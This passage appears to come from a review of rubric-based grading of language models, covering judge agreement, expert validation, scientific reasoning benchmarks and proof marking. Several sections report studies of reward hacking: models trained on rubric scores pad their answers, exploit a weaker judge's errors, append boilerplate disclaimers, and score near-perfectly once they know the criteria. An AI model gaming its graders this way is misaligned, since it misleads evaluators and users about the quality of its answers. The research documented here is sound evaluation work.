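Han and Kim also planned to have programs check some criteria, but the editor matched none of the 75 criteria to a program. It had only four to choose from, which detected repetition, cut-off endings, formatting errors and overlap with the source text, so the result is weak evidence of what programs could check in general.

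In a preliminary test, two judges agreed on a verdict that was plainly wrong. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information, and Han and Kim wrote a response consisting only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed the requirement, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving a reason. The matching verdicts alone would have given an evaluator no reason to check them.

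### Classifier judges and shared errors

Two matching verdicts would still be good evidence if judges made independent mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison on nine sets of human-labelled verdicts, described earlier, also shows how much judges' errors overlap. It included the three language-model judges and two classifiers, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider.

A classifier of this kind reads the response and all the criteria, then returns a probability for each permitted verdict. It writes no explanation, whereas the language models reason before they answer, so the two kinds of judge could make different mistakes.

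The classifiers did about as well as the language models at far lower cost. On the checklist for college chemistry answers, the five judges matched the teaching assistants' verdicts 76% to 81% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy on chemistry answers | Cost of all nine sets, relative to Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 1 |
| Decider | 80.3% | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 29 |
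| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 325 |

Jev was compared with three language models on each of the nine sets. It was significantly more accurate in four of the 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. Grading all nine sets with Jev cost about six cents. The costs in the table are for one criterion per call. With the whole rubric in one call, the language models still cost 16 to 182 times as much as Jev.

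But the judges often differed from people in the same way. Seven of the nine sets mainly use rating scales instead of yes/no criteria, and on all seven the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On essays by language learners, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models put no more than about 4% there. Their agreement averaged 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels, measured by a version of kappa that penalises larger differences more heavily.

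Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of these seven sets, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that 50.3% would have done so if the errors were independent. That estimate accounts for how often each model gives the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label, so general strictness alone doesn't explain the result. On the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

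Some of these "errors" may be faults in the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. The 96% figure covers only the most confident errors on rating scales, and the overlap was smaller across all of Jev's errors. However, more expensive language models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the confident errors, so a stronger second judge didn't solve the problem.

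Suppose two judges are each right about a yes/no criterion 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). But if the second judge repeats four in five of the first one's errors, both are right in 76% of cases and both are wrong in 16%, so when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time (76/92), barely more often than one judge alone.

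The results of combining judges fit this calculation. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept a classifier's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of the three language models. It often saved money, but it never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers set the confidence threshold using the test answers. Taking the median verdict of several judges didn't significantly improve results on any set.

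Judges' rankings of models can also agree with each other more than they agree with experts' rankings. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge with three others, at least 98.7% of the pairs of legal models stayed in the same order, but the judge and the human experts ordered 90% of pairs the same way. The comparison is rough because the experts graded only 6 of the 18 models.

Judges don't always agree more with one another than with people. In the software study, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of judges, slightly below the 0.78 to 0.88 between judges and people. Its criteria were yes/no statements that experts had already screened, which probably left less room for judges to share a misreading. But the two ranges come from different samples and partly from different models, so a small gap between them means little.

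A second judge is still useful for finding problems. If two judges disagree on a yes/no criterion, either one of them is wrong or the criterion is unclear, and a person can look at that case. Agreement between the judges is weak evidence that they are right.

### Validating a judge with expert labels

The German law study is a good model for checking a judge. The evaluator should sample weak and strong responses from the kinds of model the benchmark will test. At least three experts should then grade each response independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge decided. The paper introducing the alternative annotator test recommends 50 to 100 items per expert, but each reviewer in the German study had only 7 to 21 usable solutions.

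Verdicts on the same response tend to be correlated, so labeling a few criteria on many responses is better than labeling every criterion on a few responses. If a judge agrees with experts on 80% of 200 independent verdicts, the margin of error is about ±5.5 percentage points.

The results should include raw agreement, kappa, the share of criteria the experts marked as met, and the experts' agreement with one another. They should report agreement on pitfall criteria separately, because a judge that rarely reports an error will look accurate if errors are rare. If the evaluator adjusts the prompt or the rubric after seeing some of the experts' labels, the final figures should come from labels not used to make those changes.

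A baseline that ignores the response is also worth including. On one of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets, giving every response the same rating matched the human label 60% of the time, while Jev and the three language models matched it between 39% and 55% of the time. On a set of long answers, a rule that knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written each answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Without that baseline, an accuracy of 70% on those answers would look good.

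Checking verdicts against expert grades needn't cost much once the rubric exists. Chen and colleagues spent about $221 on having experts grade responses to 50 questions, and about $154,000 on writing the reference answers and rubrics.

Expert labels can also correct the final score. Suppose a judge marks 60% of all criteria as met. In the labelled sample, it passes 90% of the criteria that experts consider met and 20% of those they consider unmet. If p is the true share of criteria met, then:

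0.60 = 0.90p + 0.20(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.40/0.70, or about 57%. A correction matters most when the errors mainly go one way. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, for example, a classifier checked whether web pages supported the statements that cited them. It disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those, people found support that it had missed. After correcting for its errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements.

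The correction adjusts the average but doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. It is also valid only if the judge's error rates are the same on new responses as on the labelled ones. A new model that writes differently can change those rates, so the evaluator needs some fresh expert labels for that model's responses.

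## Padding, contradiction and gaming

A model can often raise its rubric score by writing more. Coverage measures only recall, so false or needless additions don't lower it. Precision would measure the share of the response's statements that are correct and needed. Without a precision measure, a response that lists every plausible statement can get full coverage despite making any number of false claims.

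### An answer that contradicts itself

Here is a new response to the ramp question, Response D:

> At the bottom, v² = 2gh. The friction force is μmg, so mgh = μmgd and d = h/μ = 20 m, whatever the mass. A heavier block presses harder on the floor, so it stops sooner. Final answer: 20 m.

The third sentence of Response D contradicts the claim in the second that mass makes no difference. D still meets K1 to K4 and scores 5/5, the same as Response A.

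Exact match on the extracted answer, "20 m", gives D full marks, and so does token F1 on the same extract. On the whole text, F1 is 0.12, because only two of the 32 tokens match the reference. Deleting the false sentence would raise F1 to 0.17, but so would deleting ten words from the true sentences. A free-form judge could mark D down for the contradiction. It could also miss the contradiction or give more weight to the correct final answer, and a reader couldn't tell which from the score alone.

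*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example of an answer that contradicts itself. A model whose training had rewarded coverage was asked to find the work done by a force on a particle that goes once around a circle, and it correctly calculated 2π. It then added a verification step claiming that the force was conservative, which would make the work zero, but it kept 2π as its answer.

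### Training on rubric scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to each question, and training makes it more likely to write responses like those with the highest scores, called rewards. With a rubric, a judge model checks each response against the question's criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether higher rewards mean better answers. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the responses with the same rubrics.

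With the weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the credits the model had newly gained on medical criteria, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained on HealthBench. The reward rose while stronger judges found that the responses met less of the rubric, and the training judge kept giving credit for content missing from the responses.

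A stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. The panel compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions under the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

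| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' emphasis on what an answer includes may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about what to avoid, including false statements, carried 8.6%. Training raised the satisfaction rate for the first kind from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate for the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

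The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy such criteria by appending boilerplate, without reasoning about safety.

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As a model's answers to a question met more of the presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims, including more wrong ones, but not a higher share of wrong ones. The extra errors seem to come mostly from the extra text.

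These results are limited because each setup had only one training run, and the evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline is correlational. The prompt for judging without the rubric also required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it favours the original model, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap.

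On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers suggest the effects are smaller there because HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and the overall rating doesn't use them, so their balance can't explain the smaller drop.

### Missing penalties or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way the reward adds up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Coverage of the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but a second score, which they call appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is based on general criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with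 more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers also checked for the incentive before training, by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. So a model could drop its most important recommendation, name one more relevant item and still get a higher reward.

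To test their explanation, they kept the criteria word for word and changed only how the reward combined them. Appropriateness after training was 26.0 when the reward summed the criteria, and 34.9 when criteria counted only if every criterion in their group was met. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave one score, it was 36.7. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered up to about 40% of the loss. The rest could still come from the rubrics' lack of penalties, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspect.

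The damage also depends on the task. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model's creative writing.

### Pitfall criteria

The obvious remedy is to add criteria about errors. Ryu and colleagues tried two approaches, starting from the same model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. In one run, they added general criteria to every rubric requiring that every part of the response be necessary and every claim be correct. In another, they gave more weight to the existing criteria about what to avoid. The table compares these runs with those using the other rewards they tested. GPT-5.4 measured coverage. It also chose between each answer and the original model's answer without using the rubric.

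| Reward | Coverage (%) | Preferred to original model (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Coverage with more weight on errors | 36.4 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

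Neither change helped much. The general criteria are probably too few and too vague, since a long answer can fail both and make up the points on other criteria. Reweighting can't help with errors that no criterion covers.

Specific pitfall criteria might work better, but someone has to predict each error, and verdicts on these criteria can be unreliable, as they were on MA-Bench. A model trained on such verdicts would sometimes lose points for mistakes it hadn't made.

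*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combines pitfalls with grouping. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and doesn't trigger the clause. This raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Without the failure clauses, appropriateness was 34.5, so most of the gain came from the grouping. The method requires one round of rewriting before training, and one wrong verdict can now cancel a whole group's points.

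Appropriateness under the grouped reward was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from different groups add up, so adding material can still raise the reward, and responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Training the model to imitate example answers, with no rubric reward, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and similar coverage. But it lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while the grouped reward left that score almost unchanged.

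### A precision term

In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues proposed a reward that includes precision. A judge model splits the response into units of about one sentence and identifies which criteria each unit helps to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, shared equally among the units that address it, so three sentences that repeat one fact get a third of a point each. The judge then sets the minimum credit a unit needs to count as necessary, and separately checks whether each unit is true.

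precision = units that are both necessary and correct / all units

The reward combines precision P with coverage R:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the F1 formula used for tokens. A larger β gives coverage more weight. Response D has four sentences. If the judge rejects only the sentence about heavier blocks, precision is 3/4, coverage is 1 and F1 is 0.86.

In the medical experiment, this reward kept most of the gain in coverage and cut response length by more than half. GPT-5.4 picked the trained model's answers over the original's 68.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% when the reward was coverage alone. On science questions, with β = 1.25, the figures were 61.5% and 38.6%. Factual correctness in medicine returned to nearly the original model's level (4.81 against 4.90 on the seven-point scale).

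Much of this improvement does not require a precision term. Rewarding a judge's overall preference, based on coverage, necessity and correctness, gave nearly the same win rate and length, and the two methods were also close under a different judging prompt. The precision term's clearer advantage was in coverage, which was five points higher.

The main new error is that a statement counts as necessary only if the rubric includes it. Suppose a response replaced D's false sentence with "Gravity cancels too, so the block would slide just as far on the Moon." This is true and shows good understanding, but it matches no key point. Precision would again be 3/4, so the reward would be the same as for the false claim. An answer therefore scores lower for including a valid insight that the rubric's author hadn't foreseen. The problem is worst for short rubrics and for questions with many good answers.

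Necessity is also hard to judge. The judge's direct verdicts on it correlated at only 0.53 with those of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. Sharing out credit among the units seems to work better. In a test on 40 responses, deleting the 40% of units ranked least necessary caused almost no loss of coverage. The method also needs several extra judging steps for every response, and training requires a very large number of responses.

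If the aim is only to grade answers, an evaluator could count false statements and ignore whether each statement is necessary. The remark about the Moon would then not lower the score. But padding a response with true statements wouldn't lower it either, and the judge would have to check each claim without a reference.

### Contradiction checks

A contradiction check is narrower and easier to apply. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) evaluated systems that search the web and write reports. It took key points from the pages that users had clicked on after searching for the same question. A judge model then measured how well each report covered these points and what share of them it contradicted.

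The judge found few contradictions. The seven systems contradicted about 0.3% to 1.7% of the key points and covered 5% to 73%. A system can also have a low contradiction rate because it says very little. Perplexity's system covered 72.5% of the key points and contradicted 1.1%. Search-R1, which gives short answers, covered 5.5% and contradicted 0.8%, so it had about ten times as many contradictions per point covered as Perplexity's system.

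The contradiction check adds one more verdict for each key point. It could miss Response D's claim about heavier blocks, which doesn't directly contradict any of K1 to K4. A judge would have to compare the response's sentences with one another to catch that claim. The check can also raise a false alarm when the key point is wrong or outdated, as Epstein's answer on rheumatic fever was. Ning and colleagues couldn't compare this measure with human preferences because too many pairs of reports tied on it.

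### Length limits

A length limit is easy to apply, and Voorhees used a length allowance in 2003 for much the same purpose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a training run in which halving the usual maximum length did little. Responses were 42% shorter than with the usual limit, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1, and coverage fell from 32.1 to 30.4. The usual training had made answers about four times as long as the untrained model's, so even the shorter ones were more than twice as long, and a tighter limit might do more.

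Length limits also penalise responses that are long for good reason, such as a derivation with every step explained. They treat all content the same, so a model that has to cut something will drop whatever earns the fewest points per word, which could be the explanation or warning the user needs most.

### Hidden criteria

A model should be less likely to learn a trick for satisfying a particular criterion if that criterion doesn't always count towards the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea by randomly leaving out some of every rubric's criteria when calculating the reward at each training step. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regularly graded the trained model's answers on other benchmarks.

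With full rubrics, the training judge's scores on medical answers kept rising, while the stronger judge's scores on the same answers rose and then fell. Leaving out about half of the criteria slowed the fall. On a science benchmark, Qwen3-8B lost 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5, and its average score late in training was 57.4 instead of 50.4. On difficult HealthBench questions, the average late in training was 30.1 instead of 28.2. Leaving out 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than using the full rubrics.

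Randomly omitting criteria needs no extra judge calls. But if the omitted criteria include the most important one, a response that ignores it loses no reward on that step. Random omission also can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. Each criterion still counted on many steps, so none was fully hidden. Criteria that never enter the reward, like the physicians' criteria behind the appropriateness score, are better for detecting gaming than for preventing it.

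### Models that are only tested

All of these training experiments used small models and optimised them heavily for rubric score. A model that is only tested with a rubric hasn't had thousands of chances to learn what the judge rewards. It may still score higher if it tends to write long answers, but there is less reason to expect its coverage and quality to move in opposite directions.

DeepResearchGym, which tested web-research systems, gives some evidence for this. When people compared pairs of reports, they usually preferred the one with better coverage (kappa 0.72). These people were co-authors of the paper, and some of the systems differed greatly in quality, so the test was fairly easy. Even so, the result differs from Mahmoud's experiment, where the rubric and the overall judgement mostly disagreed.

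A model can also exploit a rubric without training if it knows the criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the original model's instructions, its score on the medical rubrics rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while training with the weaker judge never got it above 0.38. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a report-writing system the list of nuggets its evaluators would look for, and it could reach near-perfect scores. The system also guessed some nuggets by itself, including a question about how much a court had ordered the company Bayer to pay. People had written that list without help from a language model, and Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when models draft the nuggets.

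Keeping the criteria secret until after the test prevents direct copying, but outsiders then can't check the scores. Secrecy also doesn't stop confident bluffing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't answer. In one example, a response that falsely gave a definite probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one.

A developer may also have trained a model on rubrics similar to the benchmark's, so training and testing aren't always clearly separate. Mahmoud's model never trained on HealthBench, but its HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while its overall rating without the rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. An evaluator who saw only the HealthBench scores would report an improvement. The evidence from training therefore applies most strongly to models whose developers used rubric rewards in the same field, and outsiders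 often can't tell which models those are. Evaluators can check for this problem by reporting response length alongside coverage and having experts compare a sample of answers without the rubric. If a new model has higher coverage but the experts prefer the old model's answers, the coverage gain shouldn't count as progress.

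## Whether rubrics measure reasoning better

Writing and checking key points takes much more work than storing one answer, so a rubric is worth using only if it measures something exact match misses. The usual claim about reasoning is that exact match gives full marks to lucky or flawed reasoning, like Response B's, and no marks to sound reasoning with one slip, like Response C's. Key points on the intermediate steps are supposed to correct both errors, but Responses B and C are made up, so they can't show how often either error happens.

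### Right answers from flawed reasoning

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a real example from a model. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and weighs too much or too little. How many weighings on a balance does it take to find it? The model began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the second side would normally go down whichever coin was fake. The rest of the argument relied on this useless weighing, yet the response ended with the correct answer, two. (A valid first weighing puts 2 and 3 against 5.)

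Ye and colleagues had Claude judge the reasoning in a sample of 2,000 responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model. Claude found flaws in 26% of the responses with correct answers.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, found a higher rate. They sampled 1,000 Qwen3-8B solutions to maths problems with the model's thinking mode off, split each into steps, and had a judge model mark every step right or wrong. The table covers 997 of the solutions.

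| | Every step right | At least one step wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 194 | 194 |
| Wrong final answer | 18 | 591 |

Half of the right answers came with at least one wrong step. Not all of these answers were lucky, because a solution counts as having a wrong step even if a later step corrects it. The judge's errors also affect the figure. The solutions with right answers had about five steps each, so a judge that wrongly rejected 5% of sound steps would find a flaw in 23% of perfect solutions. Wrong steps that the judge missed would lower the figure.

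The rate also depends on how good the model is, as a formula from Ye and colleagues makes clear. Let α be the share of responses with valid reasoning, and let ε be the chance that invalid reasoning still gives the right answer. If valid reasoning always gives the right answer, then:

accuracy = α + ε(1 − α)

The second term is the contribution of flawed reasoning. In the table, 785 solutions have a wrong step and 194 of those reach the right answer, so ε is about 0.25. If a stronger model reasons validly 90% of the time and ε stays the same, its accuracy is 92.5%, and only 2.7% of its right answers rest on flawed reasoning. Exact match is therefore a much better guide to reasoning for a model that is usually right than for one that is usually wrong.

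How easily a model can reach the right answer by accident also matters. Xie and colleagues ran the same step-by-step check on responses from three versions of Qwen3-8B to the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a difficult American math competition. Of the 50 responses with a wrong step, only two ended in the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are harder to guess than the coin puzzle's answer of two. The sample is small, though, and both studies used models far weaker than the current best.

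### Wrong answers from sound reasoning

The second part of the claim is harder to test. In Xie and colleagues' table, only 18 of the 609 wrong answers had every step right. Response C's faulty division is a wrong step, so the response would be among the other 591, along with responses that misunderstood the whole problem.

Xie and colleagues also counted individual steps. In the solutions with wrong answers, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct. Exact match gives no credit for these steps, though some probably deserve none, since a step can be correct without bringing the solution any closer. Measuring how often exact match fails a response like C would require separating slips from errors of understanding, which marking each step right or wrong doesn't do.

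Some responses get no marks even though they contain no errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks by faculty and graduate researchers. When they checked answers that the benchmarks had scored as wrong, they found that most of these failures were due to the grader, the reference solution or an unclear question. After they corrected the reference solutions and repaired or removed the bad questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a set of condensed matter problems. Removing questions may account for part of the rise. As with AusClinBench's false "reasoning failures", the low scores had looked like evidence of poor reasoning.

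Key points would only partly protect against this. An expert who makes a mistake in the reference solution will probably copy it into the key points that depend on it, though a sound response would still get credit for the steps before the mistake.

### FrontierScience

In December 2025, OpenAI released a benchmark that uses both kinds of scoring. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

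| | Olympiad set | Research set |
|---|---|---|
| Public questions | 100 | 60 |
| Question writers | 42 former olympiad medallists or national coaches | 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors |
| Type of question | A self-contained problem with one short answer | Part of a research project, meant to take at least three to five hours |
| What the judge compares the response with | The reference answer | A 10-point rubric |
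| What counts as correct | An equivalent number, expression or phrase | At least 7 points |
| GPT-5.2's score | 77% | 25% |

GPT-5 judged both sets. On the Research set, it returned only a total out of 10, without a separate verdict on each rubric item. One physics question concerns waves in a magnetised plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along and across the magnetic field. Its rubric gives a point for each of several derived equations and 1.5 points for the condition under which the waves become unstable. A chemistry rubric gives one point for an explanation that links the data to the underlying electronic structure, and half a point for one that only describes the pattern.

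GPT-5.2 had the best overall results. Gemini 3 Pro almost matched it on the Olympiad set with 76%, and the older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research set. Research scores have since risen. In April 2026, the website Lushbinary listed 38.3% for Meta's Muse Spark, 36.7% for GPT-5.4 and 23.3% for Gemini 3.1. These scores equal 23, 22 and 14 of the 60 public questions, so Muse Spark's lead over GPT-5.4 is one question.

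GPT-5.2's scores of 77% and 25% come from different questions as well as different scoring methods, so they don't prove that models can find answers but can't reason. A research question that takes hours would probably be harder than an olympiad problem under any scoring method. Question writers also discarded or changed questions that OpenAI's models did well on, so the difficulty of each set depends partly on how strictly they filtered it. Wang and colleagues didn't test any people, so we don't know how large the gap would be for a human expert.

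The pass mark makes the Research score even harder to interpret. A model that earned 6 points on every question would score 0%, despite earning 60% of the available points. The average number of points would be a better measure of partly correct reasoning.

Lushbinary's figures weakly suggest that marking the steps doesn't by itself produce low scores. The same three models scored 82.6, 93.5 and 87.7 on the theory paper of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, where human examiners give part marks for working. If the models were graded by the same rules, they scored high even with their steps marked. Muse Spark, which came first on the research questions, came last on this paper with 82.6.

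*CUSP*, a forecasting benchmark described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), also uses the two methods on different questions, scoring predictions with fixed rules and proposed research strategies with a rubric. *PRL-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because its judge checks both the final answers and the intermediate results on the same physics problems. But it adds the points together, and the total doesn't show how far the two parts disagree. A proper test would score the same responses both ways and have experts grade the reasoning separately.

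### Marking proofs

Mathematical proofs are hard to grade with either method. Many proof problems have no final answer to match, and in others the answer may be trivial to guess. One problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is to find every pair of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large enough n. The only such pair is a = b = 1, which a solver might try first. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that no other pair works.

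In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (October 2025), Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues introduced ProofGrader, a judge model that marks proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem. They tested it on 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six competitions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes. It received each problem with one or more reference solutions and listed what earns points, what loses points and what earns nothing. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

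One scheme is for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The solver has to prove that a polynomial has a non-real root if it has no repeated roots, its constant term isn't zero, and each of its factors of a certain degree has at least one zero coefficient.

| Step in the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to factors whose degree is one less than the polynomial's | 1 |
| Show that two of these factors have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
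| Deduce that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme also caps a proof with a flaw in the last step at 5 points, and one that stops after the second step at 3. Testing a few examples or merely stating theorems earns no points.

Five people with national olympiad or Putnam competition experience marked the proofs with these schemes. More than one person marked 41% of the proofs, and on those the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Ma and colleagues then compared the experts' marks with marks from o3, which they gave different material in each condition.

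| Material given to o3 | Average distance from the experts' mark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the problem and the proof | 1.68 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% |
| Both, median of five runs (ProofGrader) | 0.93 | 77.7% |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution did. Without either, o3 scored weak proofs too high. Its scores for proofs worth 0 to 2 points averaged 1.7 points higher than when it had the extra material.

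Partial credit also helps in choosing among imperfect proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then had different graders pick the best one. Human experts gave ProofGrader's picks an average of 4.14 points. The picks of a grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

However, the experts and ProofGrader used the same marking schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its marks agreed less with the experts' marks. Some of ProofGrader's agreement with the experts therefore comes from using the same rules for which steps earn points, and two evaluators with different schemes could give the same proof different marks.

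### Proofs that look right

Ma and colleagues read 50 of the proofs on which ProofGrader's runs differed most from the experts. It gave too much credit about as often as too little. The overrated proofs often followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, but made a false central claim. ProofGrader also treated fatal errors, such as a failed reduction to a simpler case, as minor gaps. When it was too harsh, it had often penalised one flaw twice or required a justification for every small detail.

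The first kind of error is serious for a method meant to detect flawed reasoning. A proof fails if its central claim is false, no matter how many of the expected steps it contains. Capping the score helps only if the grader notices that the claim is false.

Training could make such proofs more common. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, using marking schemes in the same format and GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The model improved on two proof benchmarks, including the one from Ma and colleagues. But the reward depends on what the judge accepts, so a proof that only resembles the scheme can also earn a reward.

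The proofs in Ma and colleagues' test are dated. In 2025, each of the three models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get a perfect score at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Newer judges should catch more false claims than o3 did, but the errors in newer models' proofs may be harder to find.

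### Valid solutions by another route

Step criteria can penalise original solutions, because an expert writes the criteria from known ones. For example, the ramp question can also be solved by comparing sliding with climbing. Sliding one metre along the floor takes as much energy as climbing 0.25 metres, since the friction coefficient is 0.25. The block started 5 metres up, so it can slide 5/0.25 = 20 metres.

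This solution is correct and shows good understanding, but it omits the speed and energy at the bottom of the ramp and the friction force. A checker that applied K1, K2 and K3 literally would fail it on all three. With K4 counting double, it would get 2 points out of 5, one fewer than Response B, whose physics is wrong.

The first remedy is to list the alternatives, as K1 to K3 do, but this works only for routes that the scheme's author knows.

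A second remedy is to let the grader match an unfamiliar step to an equivalent one in the scheme. Ma and colleagues told their human experts to treat the scheme as a reference instead of a rigid checklist, and tested judge models with both flexible and strict instructions. With flexible instructions, o3's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.96 points, compared with 1.10 under strict instructions. Strict instructions worked better for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.23 against 1.34) and o4-mini (1.27 against 1.37), which tended to give too many points. So weaker judges may need strict instructions to avoid giving bad solutions too much credit, even if they then mark original solutions too harshly.

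Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, tried a third remedy, which is to collect many solutions. Their system works in five steps:

1. A model sorts reference solutions from an online maths forum into groups that use a similar approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to mark.
3. It breaks that group's approach into main ideas and smaller steps.
4. It divides 7 points among the main ideas.
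5. It looks for errors in the proof and for contradictions with the reference, then assigns a mark.

When a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs from the 2025 olympiads without reference solutions, its marks differed from the human marks by 2.32 points on average. Giving every proof the average mark would have reduced that difference to 1.87 points. The five-step system agreed more closely with the human marks and gave partial credit more consistently.

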